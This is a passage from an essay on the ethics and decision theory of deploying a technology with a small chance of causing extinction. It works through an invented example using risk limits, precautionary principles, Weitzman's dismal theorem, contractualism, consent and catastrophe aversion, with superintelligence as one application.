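Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the government cannot allow the technology now or after ten years, because the 1% risk is 100 times the limit and the 0.5% risk is 50 times the limit.

The government should not let the company average a 1% risk over a century to meet HSE's yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, because all the danger comes at the moment of deployment. HSE takes a similar approach to short exposures. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place however briefly anyone uses the machine.

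If safety work continued to halve the risk every ten years, the technology would meet the limit after about 66 years. During that time, about 660 million people whom it could have saved would die, while expected deaths from the disaster would fall by only 79 million. The average person's yearly risk of a death that the technology would prevent is 1 in 800, more than twelve times the limit, but the limit applies only to dangers that the government permits, not to those it fails to remove.

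The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable has a similar flaw here. A ten-year delay for safety work would lose 100 million lives and save 40 million expected lives, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. An inspector who required operators to spend up to ten times the benefit would insist on the delay. That bias towards safety is defensible when a company pays for it in money, but it makes no sense when other people die as a result.

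At the same rate of progress, a government that counted only people now alive would launch at once, because waiting saves more lives than it loses only while the risk is above about 1.8%. A government that also counted 10¹⁴ future people would wait until the risk had fallen to about 1 in 700,000. By this calculation, 1 in 10,000 is the right level of risk at which to launch only if extinction would mean the loss of about 1.4 trillion lives.

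## Precaution when probabilities are unknown

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. When competent experts' estimates for a new technology differ by a factor of a hundred, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the technology meets the limit. Supporters of the precautionary principle think a government can still have good reason to hold it back. Asbestos is a standard example. Regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs while the link was unproven, and the proof came too late to prevent much of the damage.

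### Weak and strong versions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known wordings of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the stronger Wingspread statement in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

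The weak version of the precautionary principle is hard to reject. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) considers it sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*, and cost-benefit analysts can accept it too, since they already act on uncertain evidence when they multiply a loss by its probability. But it gives little guidance on how much to spend or how long to wait.

If applied consistently, the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. It therefore leads "in no direction at all", as Sunstein put it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In the invented example, the developer cannot prove that the technology is safe. But officials who want to forbid it cannot prove that a ban is safe either, and they expect a ban to result in 10 million deaths a year.

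A defender of precaution can reply that only people who want to change something have to prove their case. That is reasonable when the present situation is tolerable and we know its dangers well, but much less so when millions of people are dying of something the new technology would cure.

### When to consider only the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to defend the precautionary principle by limiting where it applies. He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

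Nobody should follow this rule all the time. Suppose one option gives a welfare of 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another gives 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, who takes his criteria from John Rawls, would use maximin only under four conditions:

- Probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
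- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

House insurance fits Gardiner's account fairly well, because the family will hardly miss the premium and losing the house would ruin them. *There is no core to precaution* disputes that Gardiner has found the core of the idea, arguing that no single rule can capture the varied safety practices of navigators.

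The requirement that outcomes be realistic stops people from blocking any project by imagining a disaster, but it is hard to say how realistic an outcome must be to count. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is sound advice, but following it requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, which maximin was supposed to do without.

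*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. On this view, a person may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known, and doesn't have to ignore the good ones. A government could then be cautious about a well-established 1% chance of extinction, which Gardiner's conditions don't cover.

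In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein also defends a principle for catastrophes, giving three reasons to take precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and unknown probabilities differ from known ones. The first two reasons concern human error, so a cost-benefit analyst can accept them without abandoning expected value as the standard.

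When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that they buy an option, which means accepting some loss now to be able to prevent the harm later. Delaying a technology can be such an option, because a government can still allow the technology later but could not undo an extinction it caused.

### The invented example without probabilities

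Suppose the government has no idea how likely a disaster is. It knows only that the technology may be safe, fatal if deployed now but not after ten years of safety work, or fatal whenever anyone deploys it. The table gives deaths over a century, in billions, including both the people the technology kills and those who die for lack of it.

| Choice | Safe | Fatal only if deployed now | Fatal whenever deployed |
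|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Allow after ten years | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Never allow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst outcome of never allowing the technology is one billion deaths, compared with eight billion or more for the other choices, so a ban is the maximin choice.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been in the same circumstances, and the rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the government allows the technology now and it would have been safe after ten years, the regret is 7.9 billion deaths. If the government bans a safe technology, the regret is one billion deaths. The largest regret from a ban is smaller than the largest regret from either of the other choices, so a ban is also the best choice under this rule.

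Another possibility is that the technology is safe and a plague will kill everyone in fifty years unless the technology is there to stop it. A ban would then lead to 8.5 billion deaths, 500 million before the plague arrives and 8 billion from the plague. The next table compares the choices with and without this possibility, again in billions.

| Choice | Worst outcome, no plague | Largest regret, no plague | Worst outcome, plague possible | Largest regret, plague possible |
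|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 8 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Allow after ten years | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Never allow | 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

When a plague is possible, maximin favours allowing the technology now, and minimax regret favours waiting. Maximin's answer is perverse. It is based on the case where the technology is fatal whenever it is deployed, in which waiting means that another 100 million people die first, and it gives no weight to the 7.9 billion lives that waiting would save if the safety work succeeds.

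Chisholm and Clarke support minimax regret because it puts some weight on the benefits a choice gives up. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, replies that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome. He imagines a dying lake that a chemical might save, though the chemical would harm the animals that drink there. If the lake dies anyway, adding the chemical will have made things worse, so Hansson's precautionary choice is to leave the lake alone. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical. Hansson may be right about what "precaution" means, but a government facing the second table would still do better to wait.

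Both rules ignore how likely the plague is, so the result depends largely on who chooses the dangers to include in the table. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh makes a related criticism of one model of AI risk, arguing that many people in the debate consider too few of the ways an existential threat could arise. Gardiner can avoid the perverse answer because no option in the second table guarantees an acceptable minimum, which is one of his conditions for using maximin, but his principle then gives the government no advice.

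### Plans that work under many assumptions

Robust decision making, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed for long-term planning, makes more use of rough probabilities. Analysts test each plan against many different assumptions instead of trying to agree on one forecast and find the best plan for it. They look for plans that do tolerably well under most of the assumptions and find out where those plans fail. Then they change the plans and test them again.

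Here is a small version with four sets of assumptions. The last four columns give expected deaths over a century, in millions. In the final column, the government does ten years of safety work, tests the technology, and allows it only if the tests, which are assumed to be perfect, find no fatal flaw.

| Chance it is fatal only if deployed now | Chance it is fatal whenever deployed | Allow now | Allow after ten years | Never allow | Wait, then test |
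|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 80 | 140 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 440 | 140 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 5% | 5% | 800 | 500 | 1,000 | 145 |
| 5% | 20% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 280 |

Waiting ten years does fairly well in the first three rows and badly in the fourth. It is worse than a ban if the chance that the technology is fatal whenever deployed exceeds 11.25%. Adding the tests fixes this weakness. The new plan, which puts Sunstein's option into practice, is best in every row except the first, where it leads to 25 million more deaths than immediate deployment.

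The improvement depends on good tests. If they miss half of the fatal flaws, expected deaths in the fourth row rise to 990 million, about as many as under a ban. Analysts using this method would therefore want to know how reliable the tests are before arguing much more about the chance of disaster.

The method still requires people to judge which assumptions to test and which results are tolerable. A plan that works in 999 cases out of 1,000 but kills everyone in the other seems robust only if the analyst implicitly treats the cases as about equally likely. Unlike maximin, though, the method shows which disagreements affect the decision.

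### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used expected value to reach a precautionary conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee a little more consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. He found that under certain conditions this amount has no limit, a result known as the "dismal theorem."

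1. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1, so that y is zero if nothing changes and strongly negative after a disaster. Suppose y follows a bell curve. If we knew how wide the curve was, we could be confident that extreme disasters were fantastically rare.
2. We have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and hardly any of them concern extreme disasters. The true curve may be much wider than it looks.
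3. Averaging over all the widths that fit the evidence gives a curve with fat tails, on which extreme outcomes are far more likely than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, the chance of a result ten standard deviations below average is about 1 in 10²³. With only about ten observations to go on, it is roughly 1 in a million.
4. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. With a risk aversion of η, its value is proportional to e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. On a fat-tailed curve the probability shrinks more slowly than that, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite.

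For example, risk aversion could be 2, and the fat-tailed curve from the third step could be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Going from y = −10 to y = −20 would then make the outcome about 1,400 times less likely, but an extra unit of consumption about 500 million times more valuable. With more data, the rising value would outweigh the falling probability only at more extreme outcomes, but the expected value of an extra unit would still be infinite.

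At y = −10, however, consumption would be less than a twenty-thousandth of what it is now, and people would have starved long before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore sets a floor at the level of consumption at which people die, and derives it from the value society places on survival. The result is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value. He calculates that if survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per head, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it is worth 100 times, which is roughly the usual value of a statistical life, the same formula gives 33%.

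Weitzman calls his result a "generalized precautionary principle". He thinks analysts who leave out extreme outcomes should have to explain why, because ignoring a small, imprecise probability amounts to setting it at exactly zero. But he asks whether the principle would freeze all progress if people took it literally, and points out that remedies such as nuclear power may have fat tails of their own.

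Weitzman would decide case by case, depending on how much we know from data and theory. For asteroids, we have good records of orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes, which gives some reason to doubt that a modified plant would take over in the wild. He thought climate change was more worrying because we know less about its extremes. By the same test, superintelligence should worry us too, because nobody has observed it and no accepted theory rules out the worst outcomes. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable threats, though he felt climate change was more critical.

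### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that people's welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when removing them would cost too much.

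He also observes that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be, while a decision depends on how much each policy would improve it. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, for example, they should not affect which policy we choose.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history, using records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that output per head fell by more than half in about 1% of country-years, largely because of wars and commodity price turmoil. He argues that larger declines become rarer quickly enough that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

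The margin looks narrower than that. Nordhaus estimates how fast the chance of losing *at least* a given amount falls as the amount grows, but puts the result into a formula for losing *exactly* that amount. Correcting for this lowers the threshold by one. For declines of more than 70%, the threshold would be about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, compared with the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman assumes. More importantly, people survived in every country in the data, so we can't learn much from these records about a new technology that might kill everyone.

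Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman wrote that he cared more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of welfare function in all his own models, so if Nordhaus rejected it for giving extreme results, he was conceding that his own results depended on an uncertain choice.

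Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, and if we count only people now alive, a disaster can kill at most eight billion. But Weitzman is also right that removing the infinity leaves an answer that depends on numbers nobody can measure well. Nordhaus suggests a useful check, illustrated with an earthquake building code. Officials could work out how far from a fault people should build if they plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore still rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends mainly on the rarest events, and officials should be open about that.

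### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers.

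This is the strong precautionary principle applied to AI. Like the Wingspread statement, it puts the burden of proof on developers and gives the public a say. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* calls the EU's AI Act an official application of the principle, but the Act's code of practice lets developers choose their own criteria for accepting risk.

Scientific consensus is easier to achieve than proof that the risk is below 1 in 10¹². But someone has to judge whether a consensus exists, and experts who disagree about the danger today may still disagree in thirty years. The signatories' proposal resembles the plan to wait and then test, but it sets no date, so the ban would be permanent if experts never agreed.

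Bostrom argues that people also die while they wait for a technology. In the invented example, a thirty-year prohibition would cause 300 million deaths. It would save more people than that only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and mostly avoidable can justify the prohibition, but someone who puts it at 1% can't, unless they also count future generations.

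Supporters of the prohibition could rely on Gardiner's narrower principle instead. Few people would deny that estimates of AI risk are unreliable or that extinction is unacceptable. It is harder to decide whether we should care relatively little about what superintelligence could add to the life we can secure without it.

If superintelligence would mainly make people richer, gains above an acceptable minimum may matter little, since further wealth adds little to a life in Jones's more risk-averse cases. But a patient whom only superintelligence could cure has no acceptable minimum to protect. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction may be one of them, but the patient could say the same of her own death.

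A better argument for the prohibition is that it covers only superintelligence, so researchers could continue to use less powerful AI in medicine. Suppose such tools could prevent eight million of the ten million yearly deaths in the invented example. A permanent ban would then allow 200 million deaths over a century instead of a billion, and it would save more lives than immediate deployment if the chance of extinction were above 2.5%, rather than above 12.5%.

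## Consent and the claims of each person exposed

Most of the methods so far add up deaths, welfare or money. Many philosophers think that this misses a question a person in danger is entitled to ask, namely why she should bear the risk. A large total benefit to other people is not obviously an answer.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still release the gas, to avoid treating one man unfairly. Ten expected deaths seem a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, but the totals leave out considerations such as consent, since they are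 the same whether the repairman volunteers or the manager orders him in.

### A right not to be endangered

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If people had a right against every increase in risk, one resident could forbid everyone else to drive in her town. A cut-off like HSE's 1 in 10,000 would avoid this by permitting smaller risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts Nozick's view that a tradition on which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights could not consistently adopt a cut-off. Hansson replies that a small chance of a great harm need not count the same as a small harm, but he agrees that the number would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

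Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks when other considerations override it. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed, traffic would stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip, but she may gain from a system in which everyone is free to drive. People also trade different risks. Someone may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, and buy from a factory beside someone else's home. But a system could benefit everyone and still be unjust if one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore permits exposure only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

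In the invented example, whether the technology works to someone's advantage depends on the alternative. Suppose the population is steady and people live for about 80 years. Then 100 million people die each year, and the technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Under a permanent ban, a healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of eventually dying of something the technology could have prevented. If the government allows it now, she has a 1% chance of dying in the disaster. Immediate deployment is therefore better for her than a ban, but worse than a ten-year wait, because most of her need for the technology is decades away. Hansson's rule leaves open which comparison matters. The demand for fairness is clearer, since a developer that kept most of the profit while everyone alive shared the danger would fail it.

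### Comparing complaints instead of totals

Another American philosopher, T. M. Scanlon, offers a more general test. On his view, contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing Bob and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. A utilitarian would kill Bob if enough people were uncomfortable. A contractualist compares Bob's complaint with each other person's separately, and would spare him because no one person's discomfort is nearly as bad as his death.

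Contractualists disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will be harmed. On the ex ante form, a complaint against a risk shrinks with the probability of harm. On the ex post form, people complain about the harm they will actually have suffered. (Rules for adding up welfare divide in a similar way, as the next section explains.)

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes an example from Johann Frick, who developed the ex ante form of contractualism. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. A doctor with one patient would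 choose it, and Frick would choose it for the million too. Afterwards the doctor could tell every family that she had done what was best for their child, given what was known at the time. The ex post form rules out the riskier vaccine because some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. In his counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive but be disfigured, reducing the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see Zeta in the ordinary box, both forms of contractualism require him to spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows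 who is where, each hostage's expected loss is 0.38 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 0.48 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante form permits the bystander to choose the ordinary box, killing whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference. But when the boxes are opaque, every hostage would have reason to agree, if asked, to the shot at the ordinary box.

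*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance. The victim in the ordinary box would then have a full complaint, since her position is already fixed. The proposal is harder to apply to a new technology. If the design either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, the 1% mostly reflects ignorance too, and the right choice would depend on a fact the government can't discover in time.

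The ex post form would ban ordinary activities such as air travel. Endörfer considers people who live under flight paths and never fly. If each of ten million such people has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury from falling debris, about ten will be hurt, and any of them has a stronger complaint than a traveller who has to stay at home. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice as a dilemma, because ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante view starts to look like cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

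### The young and the ill in the invented example

Suppose a technology would prevent some causes of death. Without it, a healthy 20-year-old has a 0.1% chance of dying from one of those causes over the next ten years, and an ill 80-year-old has a 10% chance. Deploying the technology would also expose both people to its catastrophic risk.

| | Chance of death if allowed now | Chance of death if allowed after ten years | Complaint |
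|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 1% | About 0.6% | 0.4 points against allowing it now |
| Ill 80-year-old | 1% | About 10.5% | 9.5 points against waiting |

On the ex ante form, the 80-year-old's complaint is about 24 times as strong as the 20-year-old's, so the government should allow the technology now. The verdict would be the same however many people were on each side. With a billion healthy 20-year-olds and one ill 80-year-old, the government should still allow immediate deployment, even though in expectation it would kill four million of the young and save about a tenth of a life. Refusing to add up complaints, which protected Bob from the crowd, here exposes a billion people to greater risk for the sake of one patient.

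Suppose a patient is certain to die within a week without a new technology. Launching it today carries a 49% risk of killing everyone, but one more week of work would make it perfectly safe. Waiting raises the patient's chance of death by 51 percentage points, while launching today raises everyone else's by 49. If the government compares these complaints one at a time, the patient's is the strongest, so it should launch today. Hardly any contractualist would accept this conclusion, which is a good reason not to measure complaints by chances of death in this way.

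One solution, which Francis defends, is to allow some adding up, so that many serious harms can outweigh one serious harm but no number of trivial harms can. He argues that we should sometimes protect a large number of people from a small risk of serious harm rather than save a few from certain harm. He also objects that the ex ante form gives too much priority to identified victims. On his view, the government should not launch for the sake of one patient. But it should not necessarily delay for ten years either, because in the original example waiting leads to more expected deaths than launching now.

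The 80-year-old's complaint also looks weaker on some other measures. Suppose an early death takes 60 years from the 20-year-old and ten from the 80-year-old, whenever in the decade it comes. The 20-year-old's complaint is then 0.24 years of life and the 80-year-old's is 0.95. Hers is still stronger, but it would be weaker if the technology gave her less than about two and a half years. And if years beyond 70 add little to a life, which Bostrom denies, the 20-year-old's complaint is much stronger.

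Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If the 80-year-old dies during the delay, she dies of her illness, but at deployment either she or the 20-year-old could die from something the government permitted. Whose complaint is stronger depends on how much more a death of that kind counts than a death from illness, and few people would give an exact multiple. If it counts about ten times as much, the two complaints are equal, and if it counts for more, the 20-year-old's is stronger.

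The ex post form forbids air travel, but it doesn't clearly forbid a gamble with everyone's life. Endörfer thinks that a harm counts at full strength only if it is foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. Deaths during the delay pass that test, but a 1% chance of extinction fails it. He also suggests a simpler test, that each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1/*n* of suffering the harm, which extinction passes easily. The two tests roughly agree about falling debris, which hits people independently, but they disagree when either everyone dies or nobody does. On the simpler test, someone has a full complaint of death no matter when the government deploys the technology, so the comparison is a tie.

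*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that complaints we know belong to actual people should take priority over complaints that may turn out to belong to nobody. This would further strengthen the case for early deployment, because someone will certainly die during the delay, whereas there is a 99% chance that immediate deployment kills nobody. On this approach, people who would never be born because of an extinction have no complaint, so it also leaves out the longtermists' main reason for waiting.

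### Asking eight billion people

Comparing people's complaints about a risk doesn't show whether they agreed to it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers refuse. Häggström argues that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had an even stronger duty than the driver to show restraint over the release of GPT-5, because far more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people concerned.

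Häggström acknowledges that five minutes is trivial compared with the good that such a system might do. In a closer comparison, the driver would be taking a dying passenger to hospital, but would still have to ask the other passengers. Humanity's survival after GPT-5 came out in August 2025 does not answer the objection either. An engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing has made a bad decision even if the bridge holds.

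AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) objects that a small group should not gamble humanity's future on a moral outlook that most people reject. It is a polemic against utilitarians in AI companies, and its evidence of their influence is largely personal connections and one researcher's estimates. The objection would apply equally if most people shared that outlook, because a company doesn't get permission to endanger people by sharing their values.

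One reply is that everyone endangers others. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that drivers may run people over and anyone who talks to a friend may pass on the flu, so a risk of death to others doesn't by itself settle whether an activity is acceptable. He is right, but drivers accept similar risks from one another, which is why Hansson's rule can allow traffic. The public doesn't expose AI developers to a comparable risk in return.

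Other replies start from the benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his Faust parameter, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. But this is Aaronson's own limit, and someone who would accept only 0.1% has not consented to a 2% risk. Häggström adds that developers could not apply the limit to one model at a time, because if each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

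The hardest reply for critics to answer is that unanimous consent is impossible. If each person had a veto, as patients do over their own treatment, someone would block almost every large project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this and instead asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A vote can give a government authority to act, but people who voted against the technology still haven't consented, and children and foreigners had no vote.

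Buying the product is even weaker evidence of consent. A customer can accept a risk for herself but not for a neighbour who never uses the product. Her purchase doesn't show that she accepts the risk of extinction either, since she would face the same risk if she didn't buy it.

Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. John Harsanyi assumed that they would think themselves equally likely to be anyone. In the invented example, they would have a 1% chance of dying if the government launches now and a 1.75% chance if it waits, so they would choose to launch now. John Rawls assumed that they would know nothing about the odds and would follow maximin, which gives no clear answer when someone may die under either choice. Real people know whether they are 20 or 80, so they have made neither agreement.

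Consent can be a reason to wait even when the strongest complaint is against waiting. Neither the 20-year-old exposed to a launch nor the ill 80-year-old exposed to a delay has consented, but people usually need permission to endanger others, not to refrain from endangering them. A patient also has no general right to a cure that puts everyone else at risk.

### Paying people for the risk

Where people can't refuse a risk, compensation may make it fairer. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling aircraft debris, and argues that the ex ante form can't explain why Jeb should be compensated for the arm itself. If losing an arm calls for $1 million and the risk was one in a million, the ex ante form supports paying him only $1 for his exposure. With ten million people at risk, the total is about $10 million whether everyone gets $1 or each victim gets $1 million. Endörfer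 thinks it callous to pay everyone $1 and leave Jeb to cope with his injury.

Since extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, any compensation for it has to come beforehand. For the same reason, the threat of lawsuits can discourage smaller AI disasters but not extinction. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, paying everyone alive for a 1% risk of extinction would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output.

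No developer could pay so much in cash, but it could pay partly in kind, such as by guaranteeing everyone access to the technology. For the ill 80-year-old, early access is worth more than the risk. The healthy 20-year-old would be better off waiting, and at the same value per life, compensating her for the extra 0.4 percentage points of risk would take $40,000.

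## Whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out

Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, but anyone who judges a catastrophe by its death toll has to add deaths up, and it isn't obvious how. Suppose the lives of Anna and Boris depend on a coin toss. If they share a fate, both live on heads and both die on tails. If they have opposite fates, Boris dies on heads and Anna dies on tails. Either way, each has an even chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. But two people may die if they share a fate, whereas exactly one dies if their fates are opposite.

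Someone who prefers opposite fates is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers a shared fate is catastrophe accepting, and someone who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference between two distributions of deaths with the same average, for the one in which the number of deaths varies less.

People sometimes judge it better to face a risk separately and sometimes better to face it together. The American president and vice president travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together. Each member has the same chance of dying however they split up, but if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left grieving for the others. Both reasons concern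 the people left behind, and neither shows that a death is worse in itself because others happen at the same time.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted that welfare should be summed. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, it was John Harsanyi who finally gave compelling arguments for it. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

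- A gamble is as good for a person as that person's expected welfare.
- A gamble is as good for society as the expected value of its outcomes, on some scale of how good outcomes are for society.
- If two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good for society, and if one is better for everyone, it is better for society. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of individual welfare. If society treats people alike, the weights are equal.

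The coin toss shows why. Let W be the value of an outcome for society, with W = 0 if both people die. Anna's chances are the same whether she and Boris have a shared fate or opposite fates, and so are his. By the Pareto principle, the two gambles are equally good for society, so

½ W(both live) + ½ W(both die) = ½ W(only Anna lives) + ½ W(only Boris lives)

and therefore

W(both live) = W(only Anna lives) + W(only Boris lives)

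The argument applies to any number of people. A one-in-eight-billion chance that everyone dies gives each person the same risk of death as choosing one of the world's eight billion people at random to die. The two are therefore equally bad, so the death of everyone is eight billion times as bad as one death.

That conclusion covers only what the victims lose. Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million Americans die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. He would deal with the first before the others, because losing two-thirds of the population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, because the sum also includes what the survivors lose: their families, their doctors and probably their government. Extinction would leave no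 survivors, so if it is more than eight billion times as bad as one death, the most obvious explanation is the loss of future generations.

The theorem also leaves open what we are adding up. Its welfare numbers represent how good different gambles are for a person, and some philosophers doubt that they also measure how well the person's life goes.

### Fair chances

Now suppose that Boris dies however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is still one, so a utilitarian thinks this is no worse than tossing the coin to decide which of the two dies. Diamond objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. His objection is to Harsanyi's second premise, which implies that if Anna's death and Boris's death are equally bad for society, a gamble between them can't be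 better than either death.

The philosopher John Broome replies that the outcomes are not the same, because losing a fair lottery is better than never having had a chance. If the unfairness counts as part of what happens to Boris, society can prefer the toss and still maximise expected value. Others worry that Diamond's reasoning could require endless tosses, because once the coin has landed and Boris is certain to die, fairness might seem to call for another. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer that one toss is enough, because society can take into account the chances people have already had.

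Diamond's intuition is widely shared, but it doesn't help to decide whether catastrophes are especially bad. It favours tossing a coin over choosing Boris, but it gives no reason to prefer a shared fate for Anna and Boris to opposite fates, or the reverse, because their chances are equal in both cases.

### Keeney's conflict

Some people want both to share risks equally and to avoid large disasters. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims conflict. Suppose Anna faces a 20% risk of death and Boris faces none. Giving each of them an independent 10% risk instead would be more equal, but it would create a 1% chance that both die.

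| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the risk on Anna | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Risk shared equally | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but sharing the risk creates a 1% chance that both die. Let H(1) be the harm of one death and H(2) the harm of two. Officials who judge by the number of deaths will share the risk only if

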